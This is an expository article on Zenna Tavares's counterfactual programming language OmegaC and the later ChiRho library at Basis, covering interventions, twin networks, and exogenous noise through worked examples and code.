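# Zenna Tavares on counterfactual generative models and causal probabilistic programming

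## Counterfactual questions and probabilistic programs before OmegaC

Zenna Tavares is a cognitive scientist and computer scientist who designs programming languages for reasoning about cause and effect. He earned his doctorate in cognitive science and statistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As a postdoctoral researcher there, he worked with Armando Solar-Lezama on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and with Joshua Tenenbaum's group on models of human reasoning. He then moved to Columbia University. He also co-founded and directs Basis, a non-profit research institute.

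A profile by the Columbia University Data Science Institute describes the kind of system Tavares wants to build. An expert would write down how some part of the world works, add data, and then be able to ask almost anything about its future or past. For example, the expert might infer from infection rates how easily a disease spreads, then ask whether the rates would have been lower under a different public policy. That last question is a counterfactual, which asks what would have happened under some change, given what did happen.

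Probabilistic programming languages were the natural tools for the inference about the disease, but they had no general way to express the question about the policy. Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021) introduced a language that did, OmegaC, in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*. They drew on probabilistic programming and on the theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed since the 1990s.

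### Probabilistic programs and conditioning

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that also makes random choices, and so defines a probability distribution over its possible runs. *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, by Wang, Stein and colleagues, gives a small example about a car. The car has fuel with probability 0.8 and, independently, a working battery with probability 0.9. It starts exactly when it has both. Each run of the program simulates one attempt to start the car, which succeeds with probability 0.72.

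Conditioning revises these probabilities to agree with evidence. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, describes it as restricting attention to the runs that end in a particular outcome. If the car did not start, conditioning removes the runs in which it started and divides the probability of each remaining run by their total, 0.28, to give the new distribution.

| Fuel | Battery | Car starts | Probability before | Probability after the failure |
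|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.72 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| no | yes | no | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| no | no | no | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Working systems use more sophisticated methods than discarding runs. *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (2023) distinguishes scoring, in which data adjust the weight of each run, from exact conditioning, in which the program requires an equation to hold.

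Conditioning on fuel does not tell us whether the car would have started if it had had fuel. It leaves only the second row of the table, where the battery is dead, so the probability of starting is zero. The probability would be zero for any car, because the evidence that the car did not start excludes every run in which it starts. If the owner has also looked in the tank and found it empty, no runs remain, because the tank would have to be both empty and full. Tavares and colleagues add a new operation to the language because conditioning on a variable having a value other than the one it took is a contradiction.

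### Structural causal models and interventions

Pearl's solution is to change the model, whereas conditioning would only add evidence to it. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) starts with a disease and its symptom. The geneticist Sewall Wright wrote their relation in the 1920s as y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease, y is the severity of the symptom, and u is everything else that affects the symptom. As a structural equation, this works like an assignment in a program, setting y from the values of x and u. Rearranging it algebraically to solve for x therefore doesn't imply that symptoms cause diseases.

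A structural causal model is a set of such equations, one for each variable the model explains. The u terms are the exogenous noise, background factors that influence the other variables but that the modeller leaves unexplained. The car model has three equations, in which fuel equals one noise term, the battery equals another, and starting equals "fuel and battery". All the randomness comes from the noise terms, so their values determine every other variable.

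An intervention, written do(x), replaces the equation for a variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the car model, setting fuel to "yes" gives a 0.9 probability of starting. Conditioning on fuel alone gives the same result, because nothing in this model influences both fuel and battery. Observing that the car starts makes it certain that the car has fuel, but setting the starting variable to "yes" leaves the probability of fuel at 0.8, because the intervention replaces only the equation for starting, and fuel does not depend on it.

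### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels:

- Association, P(y | x): what does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): if I take aspirin, will my headache go?
- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? The notation stands for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

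A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not true. Sales records alone cannot show what doubling a price would do, since earlier price rises may have happened in quite different circumstances. A controlled experiment could show it, but experiments have limits too, because nobody can give a patient a drug and also observe the same patient without it.

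In a hypothetical trial, half of the treated patients die, and so do half of the untreated. Two explanations fit this result. In the first, a coin flip determines whether each patient dies, and the drug does nothing. In the second, the flip determines whether each patient is someone who dies only if they take the drug or someone who dies only if they don't. Every trial of the drug, however large, would come out the same under both explanations. But the probability that a treated patient who died would have lived without the drug is 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the general result in 2022. As *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates it, two models can agree on everything at a lower level and still disagree at a higher one.

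A counterfactual answer rests on equations that data cannot fully check. Pearl points out that a mistaken causal assumption does as much damage in a large sample as in a small one, whereas a statistician's prior beliefs about a parameter usually matter less as the sample grows. Balke and Pearl showed in *Counterfactual Probabilities* that a prior distribution over the causal mechanisms yields exact probabilities, while conditional probabilities for the observed variables yield only upper and lower bounds. A probabilistic program specifies the mechanisms in full, so it gives a single number even if those mechanisms are wrong. Tavares and his co-authors took the model as given and did not address how to learn it from data.

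### The car, worked through

Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means inferring the noise from the evidence. Here the evidence is that the car failed to start, and the last column of the table gives the resulting probabilities. The probability that the battery is sound falls from 0.9 to 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64.

The action step is an intervention that replaces the equation for fuel with "fuel = yes". The evidence about starting has already been used and no longer constrains the outcome.

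The prediction step runs the altered model forward on the inferred noise. With fuel in the tank, the car starts exactly when the battery works, so the answer is 0.18/0.28, or 9/14.

Skipping abduction gives 0.9, which is the correct probability that a car of this kind would start on some other morning if someone made sure it had fuel. But it ignores today's failure, which is evidence that this car's battery may be dead. Wang and colleagues add that the 0.64 depends on the causal assumptions, here that fuel and battery are independent. If the state of the battery depended on the fuel, the same evidence would give a different number.

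Pearl's twin network reaches the same result in one pass. It puts two copies of the model side by side, one factual and one with the intervention already in place, and feeds both from the same exogenous noise. As a program:

```
fuel     = flip(0.8)
battery  = flip(0.9)
starts   = fuel and battery      # the factual car

fuel2    = true                  # the intervention
battery2 = battery               # the same battery
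starts2  = fuel2 and battery2    # the counterfactual car

condition(starts == false)
return starts2                   # true with probability 9/14
```

No variable needs two values any more, because the evidence is about `starts` and the question is about `starts2`. Both depend on the same battery, so evidence about one is informative about the other. The counterfactual is now an ordinary conditioning problem, which any probabilistic language can handle.

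The construction also bears on an old objection from the statistician Philip Dawid and others, who doubted that outcomes under incompatible treatments could have a joint probability, since nobody can observe them together. Pearl replies that each outcome belongs to its own submodel and that both are functions of the same background variables, so their joint probability is well defined. That seems right, but it makes the probability meaningful only within a model, and the two outcomes still can't be observed together.

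This approach is laborious in practice because someone has to write the second copy and, as Tavares and colleagues point out, another for each new intervention.

### Simulation programs as causal models

Pearl's theory already did all of this for models drawn as graphs, with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence, but the graphs themselves were a limitation. Tavares and colleagues equate a causal graph with a straight-line program, a finite list of operations with no branches or loops. In an earlier draft of the same paper, they imagine ecologists who find a forest overrun with rabbits and wonder whether releasing a pair of wolves some months ago would have prevented it. A standard population model can run forward from any starting state, but the ecologists know only how many rabbits there are today, so they must infer the past from a present that the wolves would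 have changed. They might also ask about releasing the wolves whenever the number of rabbits passed some threshold. A graph with a fixed set of nodes and arrows cannot represent an intervention whose timing depends on the model's run.

Thomas Icard, a philosopher at Stanford, had argued that a simulation program is already a causal model and needs no translation into a graph. Icard defines intervening on a program as holding a variable at a chosen value for the whole run and ignoring any instruction that would change it. He gives the example of a race in which a tortoise starts one step ahead of a hare and advances one step per tick. At each tick, the hare has a one-in-four chance of jumping forward one to seven steps. The loop ends when the hare catches up, so the number of variables in a run isn't known in advance.

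Suppose the hare jumped one step at the first tick, rested at the second, and jumped three steps at the third, drawing level with the tortoise at position 4. If it had stayed put at the first tick, would it have caught up by the fourth? The three-step jump carries over from the actual race, so after three ticks the hare is at 3 and the tortoise at 4. The fourth tick never happened, so its outcome is drawn at random. The tortoise moves to 5, and the hare must jump at least two steps to catch up, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

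Programs can also represent situations with an unknown number of individuals. Icard imagines an exam where every student has a pencil. Would they all have had one if five more students had come? That depends on whether somebody was matching pencils to students or there just happened to be enough, and a program can represent both possibilities without fixing the number of students beforehand.

In Pearl's equations, if A would bring about both B and C, then A together with B would still bring about C. Programs are more general and can break this rule. For example, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, each set out to help Alf unless they see the other already on the way. If Alf were in trouble, both would look, see nobody, and go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already going, Cam would stay at home. Icard also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether one variable directly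 causes another. He claims only that programs suit some kinds of reasoning, including everyday causal talk, not that they capture causation better than equations do.

In *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, Ibeling (2018) defined the probabilities of counterfactual statements about programs. The programs read their random choices from a tape of coin flips. Fixing the tape determines the actual run and every counterfactual run, so the probability of a counterfactual statement is the proportion of tapes on which it holds. The tape serves as exogenous noise, whatever the program's structure. Ibeling also gave a complete set of axioms for such statements. However, the work was a theory of Turing machines and did not provide a practical language for writing counterfactual queries.

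### Counterfactuals by hand, and MultiVerse

In practice people used Pyro, a probabilistic programming language in Python that Eli Bingham co-created. Basis later built its causal library, ChiRho, on Pyro. Pyro supported conditioning and intervention, but users had to combine them themselves to compute a counterfactual. *MultiVerse* (Perov, Graham and colleagues, 2019) includes a program that does this. It infers a distribution over the unobserved variables, samples from it, applies the intervention, and reruns the model with each sampled value set by hand.

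The recipe can give the wrong answer, as one of their examples shows. X and Z are normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Y is their sum plus noise of standard deviation 2. Someone observes Y = 1.2342 and asks what Y would have been on average had Z been −2.5236. If the noise carries over from the observed world, the answer is about −1.50. But most probabilistic programs would define Y in one line as a normal variable centred on X + Z. The noise is then not a separate variable, so inference never recovers it and the second run draws it afresh. The program returns about −2.32, with no error message. For ordinary conditioning, it makes no difference whether the model is written with a separate noise variable.

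Once the noise is a named variable, Y becomes an exact function of other variables, and random guesses almost never produce the observed value. Perov and colleagues measured this inefficiency by effective sample size, roughly the number of independent samples that a weighted set is equivalent to. With 1,000 samples, plain Pyro had an effective sample size of about 15. Pyro reached 823 with a hand-written "guide" that solved for the noise, and MultiVerse, their own prototype, reached 885 by solving for the noise automatically.

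MultiVerse uses importance sampling, which weights each sample by how well it fits the evidence. It changes the intervened variable inside each sample, recomputes whatever depends on that variable, and keeps the weight. The user writes the model once and states the observation, the intervention and the prediction in one line each. On 1,000 randomly generated causal models, MultiVerse drew samples about 14 times faster than Pyro, even after adjusting for its use of 16 processor cores, though the comparison did not use Pyro's ability to process many samples at once.

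MultiVerse users had to list by hand which variables depended on which. By default, it assumed that every run made the same random choices in the same order, so users had to do extra bookkeeping for models with branches or loops, like the hare's race. Perov and colleagues were interested in how a purpose-built language might do better. A few days before submitting their paper, they had come across the 2018 draft on OmegaC, which gave them such a language to compare with MultiVerse.

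## The OmegaC language and its do operator, 2018 to 2021

OmegaC began as an extension of Omega, a library that Tavares wrote for the programming language Julia. In his JuliaCon talk *Omega*, Tavares (2018) complained that probabilistic tools make it hard to add what one already knows, for example that physical objects persist through time. Omega let users condition on any yes-or-no statement they could write in Julia, and Tavares already listed counterfactuals among its features in the talk.

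James Koppel, who shared an office with Tavares at MIT, had started trying to find software bugs with causal inference in 2015 but had given up. Koppel told the podcast Elucidations that Tavares found a clean way to define an intervention in Omega, and that counterfactuals then required no extra work. Koppel and another officemate, Xin Zhang, joined Tavares to work out the formal semantics, the exact rules for what each program means. An early draft by these three and Solar-Lezama used a swinging pendulum and the forest of rabbits and wolves as examples. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021 added Ria Das as an author and replaced those two examples with a car crash and a diabetic patient.

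### Random variables as functions

In OmegaC a random variable is an ordinary function of a sample point, ω, which fixes the result of every chance event. Usually ω is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A coin that lands heads with probability p is the function "ω[1] < p", and a uniform draw between a and b is a + ω(b − a). A separate command, `rand`, picks ω at random and evaluates the function. Everything else in the program is deterministic, so ω serves as the exogenous noise.

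A normal variable in OmegaC is a function of ω, so it keeps the same noise in the factual and counterfactual runs. If an intervention moves its mean from 0 to 2, its value rises by exactly 2. This avoids a problem that Perov and colleagues found, in which a normal variable defined in one line loses its noise between the two runs. A small drawback is that two coins with the same definition are the same coin, so the user has to write `~` to get an independent copy.

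Conditioning `Y` on evidence `E`, written `Y | E`, gives a function that equals `Y` wherever `E` is true and is undefined elsewhere. `rand` ignores the undefined points. If ω is a whole number from 1 to 10, then 2ω conditioned on ω < 4 is 2, 4 or 6, each with probability 1/3.

A counterfactual combines conditioning with the new do operator: `(Y | do(X → x)) | E`. Tavares and colleagues illustrate it with a guessing game. A player picks a number, then ω is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 6. The player wins if the pick differs from ω by at most 1. The counterfactual question is whether a player who picked 1 and lost would have won by picking 4.

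| ω | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick 1 | win | win | win | lose | lose | lose | lose |
| Pick 4 | lose | lose | lose | win | win | win | lose |

The loss leaves 3, 4, 5 and 6 as possible values of ω. Picking 4 wins on three of them, so the answer is 3/4. Without the evidence it would be 3/7. As a program, with `λω` marking a function of ω:

```
let pick = 1 in
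let won = λω. abs(ω - pick) <= 1 in
rand((won | do(pick → 4)) | not won)
```

The intervention must not apply to the evidence. The last `won` in the program refers to the game the player actually played, with a pick of 1. If the programmer conditioned `won` on the loss first and then applied `do(pick → 4)` to the result, the intervention would change the evidence too. The program would keep only the values of ω for which 4 loses, so the probability that 4 wins would be zero.

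This mistake is easy to make, and Tavares and colleagues made it in the forest example of their early draft. They conditioned on there being too many rabbits and then applied the `do` that releases two more wolves. Under the language's rules, this gives an answer about forests that would have been overrun with rabbits even with the extra wolves, but the ecologists wanted to know about the forest they had found.

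### Why do needs lazy evaluation

An intervention has to change a variable after other variables have already used it. The standard example is three lines long:

```
let x = 0 in
let y = x + 1 in
y + (y | do(x → -1))
```

Most programming languages evaluate eagerly, so they would compute y = 1 on the second line and keep only the number. Setting x to −1 on the third line would then not change y, and the sum would be 2.

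OmegaC evaluates lazily. On the second line, it stores the expression `x + 1` with a record that x is 0, a pair called a closure. For the first `y` on the third line, it evaluates the closure and gets 0 + 1 = 1. For the second `y`, it copies the current definitions, replaces x with −1 everywhere in the copy, including inside the closure for y, and gets −1 + 1 = 0. The total is 1. The original definitions don't change, so the factual and counterfactual values can appear in the same sum.

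The replacement reaches closures inside other closures, so it works however many steps lie between x and y. The new definition can also use the old value, as in `x → 2 * x`. And x can be a function, so one intervention can replace part of a simulation. Tavares and colleagues describe one exception in an appendix. OmegaC computes a function's arguments before calling it, so a `do` inside the function cannot change how those arguments were computed.

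They also recount in the appendix that they came to think the operator was "far too elegant to not already exist". They eventually recognised it as a variant of dynamic scope, an old rule, used in the Emacs text editor's programming language, under which a variable inside a function takes its value from wherever the program calls the function. Every known use was eager, and the only discussion of a lazy version they found was a blog post that called dynamic scope and laziness incompatible. In *Dynamic Scope + Laziness = Counterfactuals*, Koppel, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2021) therefore presented counterfactuals to programming-language researchers as a combination of "two features previously thought useless".

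### Richer interventions

Setting a variable to a constant is often unrealistic, since real interventions can fail or have side effects. Tavares and colleagues adapt one of Pearl's examples to show what else `do` can express. A court orders an execution with probability 0.7. If it does, riflemen A and B both fire. A's calmness, C, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and if C is below 0.3, A fires out of nerves whatever the court decides. The prisoner dies if either man fires.

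They give the code for each intervention but no results. The probabilities are easy to work out by hand, here with both of the coin flips set to one half:

| Intervention | Change to the program | Prisoner dies | Would still have died, given that he did die |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.790 | 1 |
| Constant: A does not fire | A → 0 | 0.700 | 0.886 |
| Conditional: B fires only if A is nervous | B → (C < 0.3) | 0.790 | 1 |
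| Mechanism change: it takes both shots to kill | D → A and B | 0.700 | 0.886 |
| Parametric: A is calmer by a fifth | C → 1.2 × C | 0.775 | 0.981 |
| Partial compliance: stopping A works half the time | A → 0 or A, by coin flip | 0.745 | 0.943 |
| Fat hand: stopping A also stops B half the time | A → 0, and B → 0 or B, by coin flip | 0.350 | 0.443 |

The conditional intervention makes no difference, because A still fires whenever there is an order or an attack of nerves. Several of the other interventions work only if the new definition can refer to the old one. For example, to express that an attempt to stop A might fail, the program must refer to what A would otherwise have done.

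### What the theorem shows

Tavares and colleagues prove that `do` is not syntactic sugar in the core of OmegaC, meaning that local rewriting cannot remove it.

Their proof follows a method of the computer scientist Matthias Felleisen. It needs two pieces of code that behave identically inside every program without `do`, but differently inside some program with it. Both pieces take a function f and return a new function. The first piece calls f each time the new function is used, whereas the second calls f once at the start and stores the answer. Without `do`, and with the random draw fixed, nothing f depends on can change, so the two always agree. Once the second piece has stored its answer, a program with `do` can change a variable that f reads, so that the first piece yields 1 and the second yields 0. If a local rewriting could eliminate `do`, the two pieces would still behave differently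 inside the rewritten program, which is impossible without `do`.

In their draft, Tavares and colleagues explain how to remove any `do` by hand, by copying the definition of the affected term and replacing the variable throughout, so the theorem doesn't mean that OmegaC can compute anything other languages can't. This is the same work as writing out the second car in a twin network. It isn't a local rewriting, because it needs definitions from elsewhere in the program. The theorem therefore establishes that `do` saves work that no simple macro could save. It applies only to OmegaC's core. Python, for instance, can retrieve a function's source code, and Tavares and colleagues suggest that one could build interventions there by editing that code and running the result.

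### Predicate exchange

To answer a query, the system must find values of ω that fit the evidence. Trying them at random has almost no chance of working when the evidence is a photograph. OmegaC instead uses predicate exchange, a method that Tavares, Burroni and colleagues (2019) developed in *Soft Constraints for Inference with Declarative Knowledge*.

The method turns a yes-or-no condition into a score between 0 and 1. If the condition is that two quantities are equal, the score is exp(−r²/α), where r is the distance between them and α is a "temperature". Almost any value scores close to 1 at a high temperature, but only near-perfect matches do at a low one. The method runs several random searches at different temperatures and occasionally swaps their positions, so that the hot searches explore widely and the cold ones settle on good matches. For exact answers, it keeps only the positions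 that satisfy the original condition.

This works for many conditions that defeat standard methods, but it has three weaknesses. First, if a condition requires two continuous quantities to be exactly equal, which has probability zero, the temperature has to stay above zero and the answer is approximate. Second, branches in a program can mislead the search. Suppose the program requires x = 1 if x is positive and x = −100 otherwise. At x = −1 the score reflects the long distance to −100, although 1 is close by. Third, the method cannot detect an impossible condition, such as x being both above 1 and below −1, so the user has to avoid such conditions.

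### The case studies

In the ICML paper's main example, an expert witness has one frame of video from a crash in which a driver hit a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstruction. The witness writes a model with uncertain starting positions and speeds for the car and the pedestrian, a rule for the driver, a simulation of the motion and a function that renders each moment as an image. She conditions on the frame and on the crash, then sets the car's initial speed to 14, the speed limit.

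The car would probably still have hit the pedestrian. Tavares and colleagues plot a histogram of how close it would have come and describe the probability of a crash as high, without giving a number. A second query, which takes one more line of code, moves the obstruction. Both answers depend heavily on the rule that the driver brakes hard as soon as the pedestrian is visible and otherwise keeps a constant speed. A rule that careful drivers slow down near blind spots could change the verdict on this driver.

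In the second study, the researchers ask whether a diabetic patient could have avoided an episode of low blood sugar by eating more. The variables come from a real dataset of glucose readings, steps, insulin injections and meals. A neural network models their rates of change, with random noise added to its weights to represent uncertainty. The researchers also ask when someone intervened, given that they did and the patient avoided the episode. Under the model, the intervention is more likely to have been early in the day. This query conditions on what happens in the intervened world, which is awkward to express in systems that apply interventions after conditioning.

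`do` treats whatever mechanism the network has learned as causal, but the study doesn't establish that the network has learned how food affects blood sugar. Patients often eat because their sugar is low, so a network can predict their records well and still get the effect of an extra meal wrong.

In the third study, simulated people move around a 7-by-6 grid containing three islands. Each person has preferences that depend on their island of origin, and plans a route accordingly for 100 steps. The question is how an observed pattern of migration would have differed if there had been a barrier between two of the islands. The researchers made up the observed pattern.

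The last example concerns but-for causes. An event C is a but-for cause of E if E would not have happened without C. In OmegaC, this means that C and E are both true at a particular ω, and that some other value for the variables in C makes E false at the same ω. To find such a value, the program uses gradient descent, which improves a guess by repeated small steps, to make the softened version of E from predicate exchange as false as possible. It correctly finds that a projectile's launch angle caused it to hit a ball, and that a grey sphere keeps a viewer from seeing a yellow one.

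A successful search proves that a but-for cause exists, but a search can also fail just because gradient descent got stuck. The but-for definition also has a problem in the riflemen example. If the court gives the order, both men fire, and neither shot is a but-for cause of the death, because the other would have been enough. Koppel acknowledged on Elucidations that there is a large literature on why this definition of causation is unsatisfactory.

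All four studies are demonstrations on models that the researchers wrote or trained, and none measures accuracy against known answers, so readers of the OmegaC paper can't tell how far its histograms are from the exact answers. MultiVerse had better evidence of accuracy. Perov and colleagues computed exact answers for their 1,000 random causal models and found that MultiVerse, with 5,000 samples, was off by about 0.005 on average, against 0.007 for Pyro. Those models were small networks of yes-or-no variables, much simpler than a rendered street scene.

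### The criticism of Pyro and MultiVerse

Tavares and colleagues object that Pyro and MultiVerse run inference before changing the model. In OmegaC, conditioning and intervening each turn one random variable into another, which can itself be conditioned or intervened on. A user can therefore alter both the factual and the counterfactual world, then run inference once on the complete query. Tavares and colleagues argue that doing this in Pyro would take two rounds of inference, if it is possible at all, and that the approximation errors would accumulate.

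They criticize MultiVerse for depending on importance sampling and for lacking a formal semantics, which leaves it unclear which combinations of observing and intervening make sense. The second criticism is fair, though Perov and colleagues had explained in a footnote how to condition the counterfactual world by adjusting the sample weights.

The side-by-side comparison with Pyro is less fair. Tavares and colleagues write the rifleman query in nine lines of OmegaC and several dozen of Pyro. Their Pyro program estimates the probability of an order and the probability of nerves separately, given the death, and then wrongly treats the two as independent. If the prisoner died without an order, A must have been nervous. The error doesn't affect the answer to the question they chose, whether the prisoner would have died had A not fired. But if they had asked the same about B, the program would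 have given a probability of about 0.93 instead of 1, which is correct because A fired in every case where the prisoner died. The Pyro program that Perov and colleagues wrote for their own comparison avoids the error by sampling the unobserved variables together.

### Limits of the language

Some causal inference methods can work when the user knows only that one variable affects another, but OmegaC requires the user to supply the function that relates them. It also does not check whether an intervention makes sense. If a program assumes a quantity is positive, setting it to a negative number may produce meaningless results.

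`do` works on names, so it cannot change an unnamed value, such as the `x + 2` in `2 * (x + 2)`, or a variable hidden inside a function. Because the glucose study's simulation keeps the patient's state inside a function, the researchers added a second function that did nothing, only so that `do` could replace it later. This works only if the modeller foresees where someone will want to intervene, which weakens the claim that new questions need no changes to the model.

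A Haskell interpreter implements the full semantics. The practical version is in Julia. Because Julia evaluates eagerly, this version has to intercept calls to random variables as the program runs, and it can intervene only on random variables. To change a constant such as c = 5, the user must first redefine it as a random variable that always equals 5.

The hardest problem arises when an intervention changes which variables exist. Tavares and colleagues give the example of a program that builds a random five-digit number from ω[1] through ω[5] and multiplies it by ω[6]. If an intervention reduces the number of digits to four, the program takes its multiplier from ω[5], which supplied a digit in the factual run. The factual and counterfactual worlds then use the same random number for different purposes.

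OmegaC addresses this by labelling each random draw with its place in the code and the number of times the program has reached that place. The multiplier then keeps its own number however many digits there are. But counting is only a convention, and it can match the wrong draws. Suppose a simulated clinic draws each patient's recovery at the same line of code, in order of arrival. An intervention that admits an extra patient at the front of the queue would give each of the others the draw that had belonged to the patient behind them, and the last patient a new draw. A modeller who notices the problem can prevent it by giving each patient an explicit identifier, which the language allows.

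## ChiRho and causal programming at Basis, 2020 to 2026

OmegaC required modellers to learn a new language and give up the inference methods and neural-network tools available elsewhere. Basis instead built ChiRho as a library that adds causal operations to Pyro.

### From a reading group to Basis

The ideas behind ChiRho came out of a reading group that Eli Bingham organised from 2020. Its members, who met about once a week, were Bingham, Tavares, James Koppel, Alex Lew, Robert Ness, Jeremy Zucker and Sam Witty (Witty, 2023, *Bayesian Structural Causal Inference with Probabilistic Programming*). Bingham had co-created Pyro, and Tavares and Koppel had worked on OmegaC. Witty and Lew had helped build a prototype in Gen, another probabilistic language. The prototype carried out interventions by rewriting a model's source code.

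The seven wrote *Causal Probabilistic Programming Without Tears* as equal authors, and Witty presented it at the International Conference on Probabilistic Programming in 2021. Witty later joined Basis, which Bingham and Tavares had co-founded. The repository for Basis's *Causal Reasoning with ChiRho* dates from 26 September 2022. Hoyt, Bakker and colleagues credit ChiRho to Bingham and Witty in *Causal identification with $Y_0$* (2025). Tavares contributed to the ideas behind ChiRho through OmegaC and the joint paper.

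### An intervention as a change to a program

In ChiRho, a causal model is an ordinary Pyro program. The example in Basis' *Causal probabilistic programming without tears*, the library's tutorial, uses invented numbers about stress, smoking and cancer. Half the population is stressed. Of the stressed people, 80% smoke, and of the others, 20% do. The probability of cancer depends on both stress and smoking:

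| | Doesn't smoke | Smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Not stressed | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Stressed | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Four in five smokers are stressed, so their cancer rate is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71. Only one in five non-smokers is stressed, and their rate is 0.24. If everyone were made to smoke, half of the smokers would be stressed and the rate would be 0.50. If everyone were prevented from smoking, the rate would be 0.45. Smoking therefore raises the risk by 0.05, and stress accounts for the rest of the 0.47 gap between smokers and non-smokers.

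A programmer could make this intervention by hand with one extra line:

```
stress = sample("stress", Bernoulli(0.5))
smokes = sample("smokes", Bernoulli(p_smokes[stress]))
smokes = 1                                  # the intervention
cancer = sample("cancer", Bernoulli(p_cancer[stress, smokes]))
```

ChiRho's `do(model, {"smokes": 1})` has the same effect without any editing. `do` takes a program and returns a new one, which can be passed to `do` again or to any of Pyro's own tools.

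ChiRho does this with Pyro's effect handlers, which wrap around a program and determine how each `sample` statement obtains its value. One handler might draw the value at random, another might supply observed data, and ChiRho's substitutes the value set by an intervention. Because the handler is in place before the program starts, everything downstream uses the new value. ChiRho therefore works in ordinary Python and does not need OmegaC's lazy evaluation.

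### Two worlds in one run

ChiRho has a handler for counterfactuals, `MultiWorldCounterfactual`, which keeps the factual and intervened worlds side by side. In a model of stress, smoking and cancer, for example, an intervention on smoking gives the variable `smokes` two values, one for each world. Cancer depends on smoking, so it also gets two values. Stress comes before smoking, so both worlds share a single value for it. The result is a twin network that duplicates only the affected part of the model.

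ChiRho stores these values as arrays with an extra dimension for each intervened variable, so PyTorch, the numerical library underneath Pyro, can compute all the worlds at once. These arrays can grow quickly, because in the structure Wang and colleagues define, a quantity that depends on n separate interventions needs up to 2ⁿ values.

The design addresses the OmegaC paper's main criticism of Pyro, that a counterfactual needed two rounds of inference whose errors would accumulate. Perov and colleagues made the related complaint that the separate steps of a Pyro counterfactual could not share optimisations because no step had access to the whole query. In ChiRho, the whole query is one Pyro program, and the user runs inference on it once, with any method Pyro provides.

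ChiRho's `condition` operation also applies data only to the factual world. This prevents the mistake about the forest in the early OmegaC draft, where an intervention changed the evidence.

### Uncertainty about the model

The smoking example assumes that the modeller knows every probability. A more realistic program first draws the probabilities from a prior distribution. With a uniform prior on each, the predicted effect of smoking spreads widely around zero, because nothing in the model yet favours harm over benefit.

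The causal structure can also be uncertain. Basis writes a second program in which cancer influences smoking instead of the reverse, and chooses between the two programs with a coin flip. Smoking has no effect on cancer in about half of the simulations, so the distribution of effects has a sharp peak at zero.

The user conditions the program on data to learn from evidence. Basis does this with data on 10,000 simulated people, for whom smoking raises the cancer rate from 0.10 to 0.60. But Basis fixes the structure in advance and learns only the probabilities.

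Survey data of this kind could not determine the structure, because either program can reproduce any pattern of stress, smoking and cancer. The priors would still shift the probability toward one program, possibly the wrong one. With the tutorial's uniform priors and unlimited data from the same simulated population, the probability that smoking causes cancer would fall from 0.5 to about 0.39, even though smoking does cause cancer in that population.

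### Why counterfactuals need explicit noise

In the tutorial's model, `MultiWorldCounterfactual` draws cancer separately in each world. This does not change the average effect, which depends only on the cancer rate in each world, but it can give wrong answers about one person. If a stressed smoker who got cancer had been made to smoke, nothing would have changed, so they would certainly still have got cancer. The program instead draws a new outcome and gives a probability of 0.85.

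As in the example from Perov and colleagues, the remedy is to write the noise as a separate variable. Let u be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and let a person get cancer if u is below their risk. Both worlds then share the same u. The smoker got cancer, so u was below 0.85. They would also have got cancer without smoking if u was below 0.80, and given that u was below 0.85, the probability of this is 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94.

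But other equations for the noise fit the same risks. If u determines the outcome for a person who smokes and 1 − u determines it for the same person not smoking, the answer drops to 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76. Every experiment would give the same results under both versions. The risks alone show only that the answer is between 0.76 and 0.94.

The drug trial from earlier comes down to an even simpler pair of models, which give opposite answers. Let U be a fair coin, with values 0 and 1, and let X be something an experimenter can set to 0 or 1:

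| | Model 1: Y = U | Model 2: Y = U xor X |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X was 0 and Y was 1. What would Y have been had X been 1? | 1 | 0 |

Changing X has no effect on Y in the first model, but it always flips Y in the second, where "xor" means that Y is 1 when exactly one of U and X is 1.

OmegaC makes the noise explicit by default, but the user still assumes a particular equation and may not notice doing so. ChiRho has tools for rewriting a model with explicit noise and for conditioning on variables that become exact functions of others as a result. Basis' *Causal Reasoning with ChiRho* warns, in Pearl's words, that "behind any causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption".

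### Can the data settle the question?

ChiRho returns a probability distribution whether the data or the prior determines the answer. Causal researchers separately study identification, which is whether a given set of assumptions and kind of data determine a unique answer. Witty's thesis includes a test for identification that uses gradient descent to search for two models that fit simulated data equally well but imply different effects. If the search finds such a pair, collecting more data of the same kind will not show which effect is correct.

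Hoyt and colleagues, including Zucker from the reading group, built Y0, a Python package that takes a causal graph and a causal question and derives a formula for the answer if one exists. They list identification for languages like ChiRho as future work.

*Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) builds the check into a small language, in which a program stops with an error if the graph does not determine the answer. This is safer than returning a number that depends on the prior. In one example, the observed remission rate is 81.3% for treatment A and 83.8% for treatment B, but doctors gave A mostly to patients with a harder variant of the disease. The language rewrites the intervention as ordinary conditioning on the data, weighted by how common each variant is, and returns 86.7% for A and 80% for B. It handles only interventions, not counterfactuals.

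### Robust estimation

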